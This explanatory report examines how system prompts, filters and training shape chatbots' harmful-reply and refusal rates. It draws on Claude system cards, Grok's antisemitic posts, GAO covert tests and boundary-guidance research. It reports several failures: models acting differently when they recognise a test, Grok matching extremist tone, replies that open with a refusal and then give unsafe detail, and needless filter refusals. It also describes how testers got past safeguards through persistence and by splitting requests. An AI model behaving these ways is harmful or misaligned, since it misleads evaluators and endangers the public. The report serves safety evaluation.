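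The automatic safety grader judges replies against OpenAI's policy, so if OpenAI allowed more detail about car theft, the same reply could change from unsafe to safe. The severity grader and the human reviewers are useful partly because they did not work from the policy. But they rated each reply separately, and the reward also scores each reply separately. A user who asks ten separate questions about a firing circuit might get ten permissible answers that together amount to the instructions GPT-5 withheld.

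## How often deployed chatbots still produce harmful text

Companies add several layers to a trained model when they deploy it as a chatbot. They put a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions, before the user's first message. They also use filters to check requests and replies, and they ban accounts that seek dangerous material. A published rate of harmful replies therefore depends on which of these layers were active during the test, as well as on the model's training.

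### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives results with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. Anthropic ran the tests itself, with its filters off. The test prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and included both harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The table compares Fable 5.1 with three other recent Claude models, and the columns marked "site" give results with the system prompt.

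| Model | Harmful replies, no system prompt | Harmful replies, site | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made Fable 5.1's harmful replies about eleven times rarer without changing any of the model's parameters, though it also caused a few needless refusals. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies more often than the other three models, but with one it did about as well as the best of them.

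Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make injecting safer. Much safety training mainly affects the opening words of a reply, and here the rest of the reply broke Anthropic's rules even though it opened with a refusal.

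Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it counted many of these replies as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. A drug charity might consider some of them good advice. OpenAI's safe-completion training also encourages partial answers, so the two companies' graders could disagree about the same reply.

Anthropic also uses the system prompt to correct faults it finds after training. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported that their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problem, and Anthropic put off changes to training until later models.

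Longer conversations are harder to keep safe. In these tests, another Claude model followed a plan written by Anthropic's policy experts and played a user who gradually steered the conversation towards harm. Without a system prompt, the new model did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

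A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the conversations, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so their results do not show whether the rates in the table are too low.

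### Grok's antisemitic posts

Instructions can also make a model's replies worse. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologised. It blamed an update to the software around the chatbot rather than the underlying language model.

According to xAI, the update left outdated instructions active for 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In threads with extremist posts, Grok matched their tone. xAI removed the instructions.

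This explanation comes from xAI and leaves out how thoroughly the company had trained Grok against hate speech, so weak training may also have contributed. But the explanation is plausible, because training changes the probability of a reply given everything that comes before it, including the system prompt.

Suppose that before preference training, the odds of an insult after an ordinary question are 1 to 100. At the RLHF optimum with β at 1, a penalty of two points divides these odds by 7.4, so insults become very rare. If instructions to match an abusive thread raise the starting odds to 10 to 1, the same penalty lowers them only to 1.35 to 1, so the chatbot still insults people 58% of the time. A larger penalty would reduce insults further, but only if it carried over to prompts like these.

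Training on good examples has the same weakness, since a model that has learned to answer politely after ordinary prompts may not do so after unusual instructions. InstructGPT was trained with both good examples and RLHF, yet it followed instructions to be offensive. Whichever training signal a developer uses, including hostile instructions in training can reduce the problem, but the developer cannot include every instruction that someone might later write.

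### Covert tests by a US government agency

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested complete products, with their system prompts and filters in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how investigators tried that spring to get help planning attacks from the four most used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two, chosen at random, for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

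Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI and began with prepared prompts, which all four chatbots refused. The investigators then got past the refusals by continuing the conversations and using common techniques for getting around safeguards.

Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information for an attack, including a method and specific targets. GAO consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged the information viable, meaning a person could probably carry out plans based on it. It did not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. The information was not new, but GAO found that the chatbots could turn it into a plan within hours, rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise take.

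The safeguards did respond to the tests by refusing requests, removing text or suspending accounts, but some responses came too late to matter. One company suspended the investigators' account only after GAO had finished testing and already had what it wanted.

The tests do not show how often the chatbots give harmful replies or how they rank against each other. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform and that GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which result. All four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards.

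#### Low rates and persistent users

These results are compatible with very low rates of harmful replies. OpenAI told GAO that three of the 325 ChatGPT replies it had reviewed (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO still judged that the conversations as a whole had produced viable information for an attack.

One reason is that an attacker can keep trying. Attacks on Fable 5.1 with its system prompt succeeded 0.47% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them at that rate would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may never work, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than this estimate.

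Harmless replies can also add up to a harmful result. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software attacks with the filters on. In ten sessions, its testers made progress by splitting the work into requests that looked defensive or educational, without mentioning the overall goal. The safeguards blocked requests in which they stated the goal.

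Four of the ten sessions ended with a working attack, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could achieve similar results on their own. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that Fable 5.1 made an attack easier.

### Refusals that come from filters

Filters can also cause needless refusals, which tests of the model alone do not measure. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5 would pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

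Without filters, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators counted about 35% of tasks as refused. These figures could all be accurate, because questions about biology and cybersecurity are common in technical tests but rare among most users' requests.

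Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. The company still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A biologist would have seen far fewer refusals than in June from a model with the same name.

Access also depends on who the user is. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, so an approved laboratory and a member of the public can get different answers from the same parameters.

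### Why the figures cannot rank training methods

Good training and a good filter can look the same from the outside. Suppose one company's model gives harmful replies to 5% of harmful requests, and its filter catches 90% of those replies. Another company's model gives harmful replies to 0.5% of harmful requests and has no filter. Users of both products receive harmful replies to 0.5% of harmful requests, although the first model is ten times as likely to write them.

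Testing the models without filters would remove this problem, but it would still not show which part of the training made the difference, because companies do not publish enough detail. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among the things Anthropic has not disclosed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the training data for GPT-5.2 only as a mixture of public information, material from partners, and text from users, trainers and researchers. Readers cannot tell from either document how much the models learned from good examples and how much from low scores.

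The companies' tests also differ. Anthropic's single prompts include direct requests in seven languages, while OpenAI picks conversations that its earlier models handled badly. A higher rate of harmful replies from OpenAI's models could simply mean that the company's prompts were harder. Even Anthropic's figures for the same model vary between system cards, because the company regularly updates its tests.

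### Training a model to suit its filter

A filter also changes what training needs to achieve. Without one, the model has to avoid harmful text by itself. With a reliable filter, a harmful reply does little damage if the filter recognises it, so the worst replies are those the filter cannot classify with confidence.

In this situation, simply training the model to pass the filter can backfire, according to Ball and Haupt (2026) in *Don't Walk the Line*. They consider a filter that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score reaches a cutoff, here 0.5. If the score is an accurate probability that the reply is harmful, the filter is correct for 95% of replies that score 0.05 or 0.95, but for only half of those at the cutoff. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that the whole system does worst at the cutoff if showing a reply becomes less valuable as its score rises,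 blocking it becomes no less valuable, and the two are equally valuable at the cutoff.

Their method, boundary guidance, trains the model with the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from a reward model. The second term grows as the reply's score moves away from the cutoff in either direction. The table compares this term with a simple reward of 1 for any reply that passes the filter.

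| Reply | Filter's score | Shown to the user | Reward for passing | Boundary term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly safe | 0.05 | Yes | 1 | 0.45 |
| Borderline | 0.45 | Yes | 1 | 0.05 |
| Clearly harmful | 0.95 | No | 0 | 0.45 |

The simple reward scores the borderline reply no lower than the clearly safe one. If the borderline reply is also slightly more helpful, training will favour it, even though the filter is nearly as likely to be wrong about it as right. The boundary term lowers the reward for the borderline reply, but rewards the clearly harmful reply as much as the clearly safe one. It penalises uncertainty instead of harm, and relies on the filter to keep harmful text from the user.

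The researchers tried the method on four chatbots, using reinforcement learning on 7,880 prompts. About half of these were jailbreaks, and the rest were mostly ordinary instructions. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, as the filter, and then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to judge the text that users would see.

| Model | Confident filter scores on jailbreaks, before and after | Harm score, before and after | Change in helpfulness score |
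| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80%, 97% | 0.27, 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87%, 97% | 0.19, 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93%, 97% | 0.07, 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%, 100% | 0.14, 0.03 | −0.05 |

(A confident score is one below 0.1 or above 0.9. The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B models were not statistically significant.)

Harm fell in every model with little or no loss of helpfulness. But a blocked reply automatically received the best possible harm score, so the improvement could come from safer replies or from harmful ones that were easier for the filter to catch. The main comparison was with the same chatbots before this training, so it does not measure how much better boundary guidance works than training a model only to pass the filter. Replies during training were at most 96 tokens long, too short for most detailed instructions.

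The method only makes sense while the filter stays in place. Anyone who downloads a model with public parameters can run it without the filter, and would see the clearly harmful replies that the filter blocked. The developer of such a model still has to make harmful replies rare through training.
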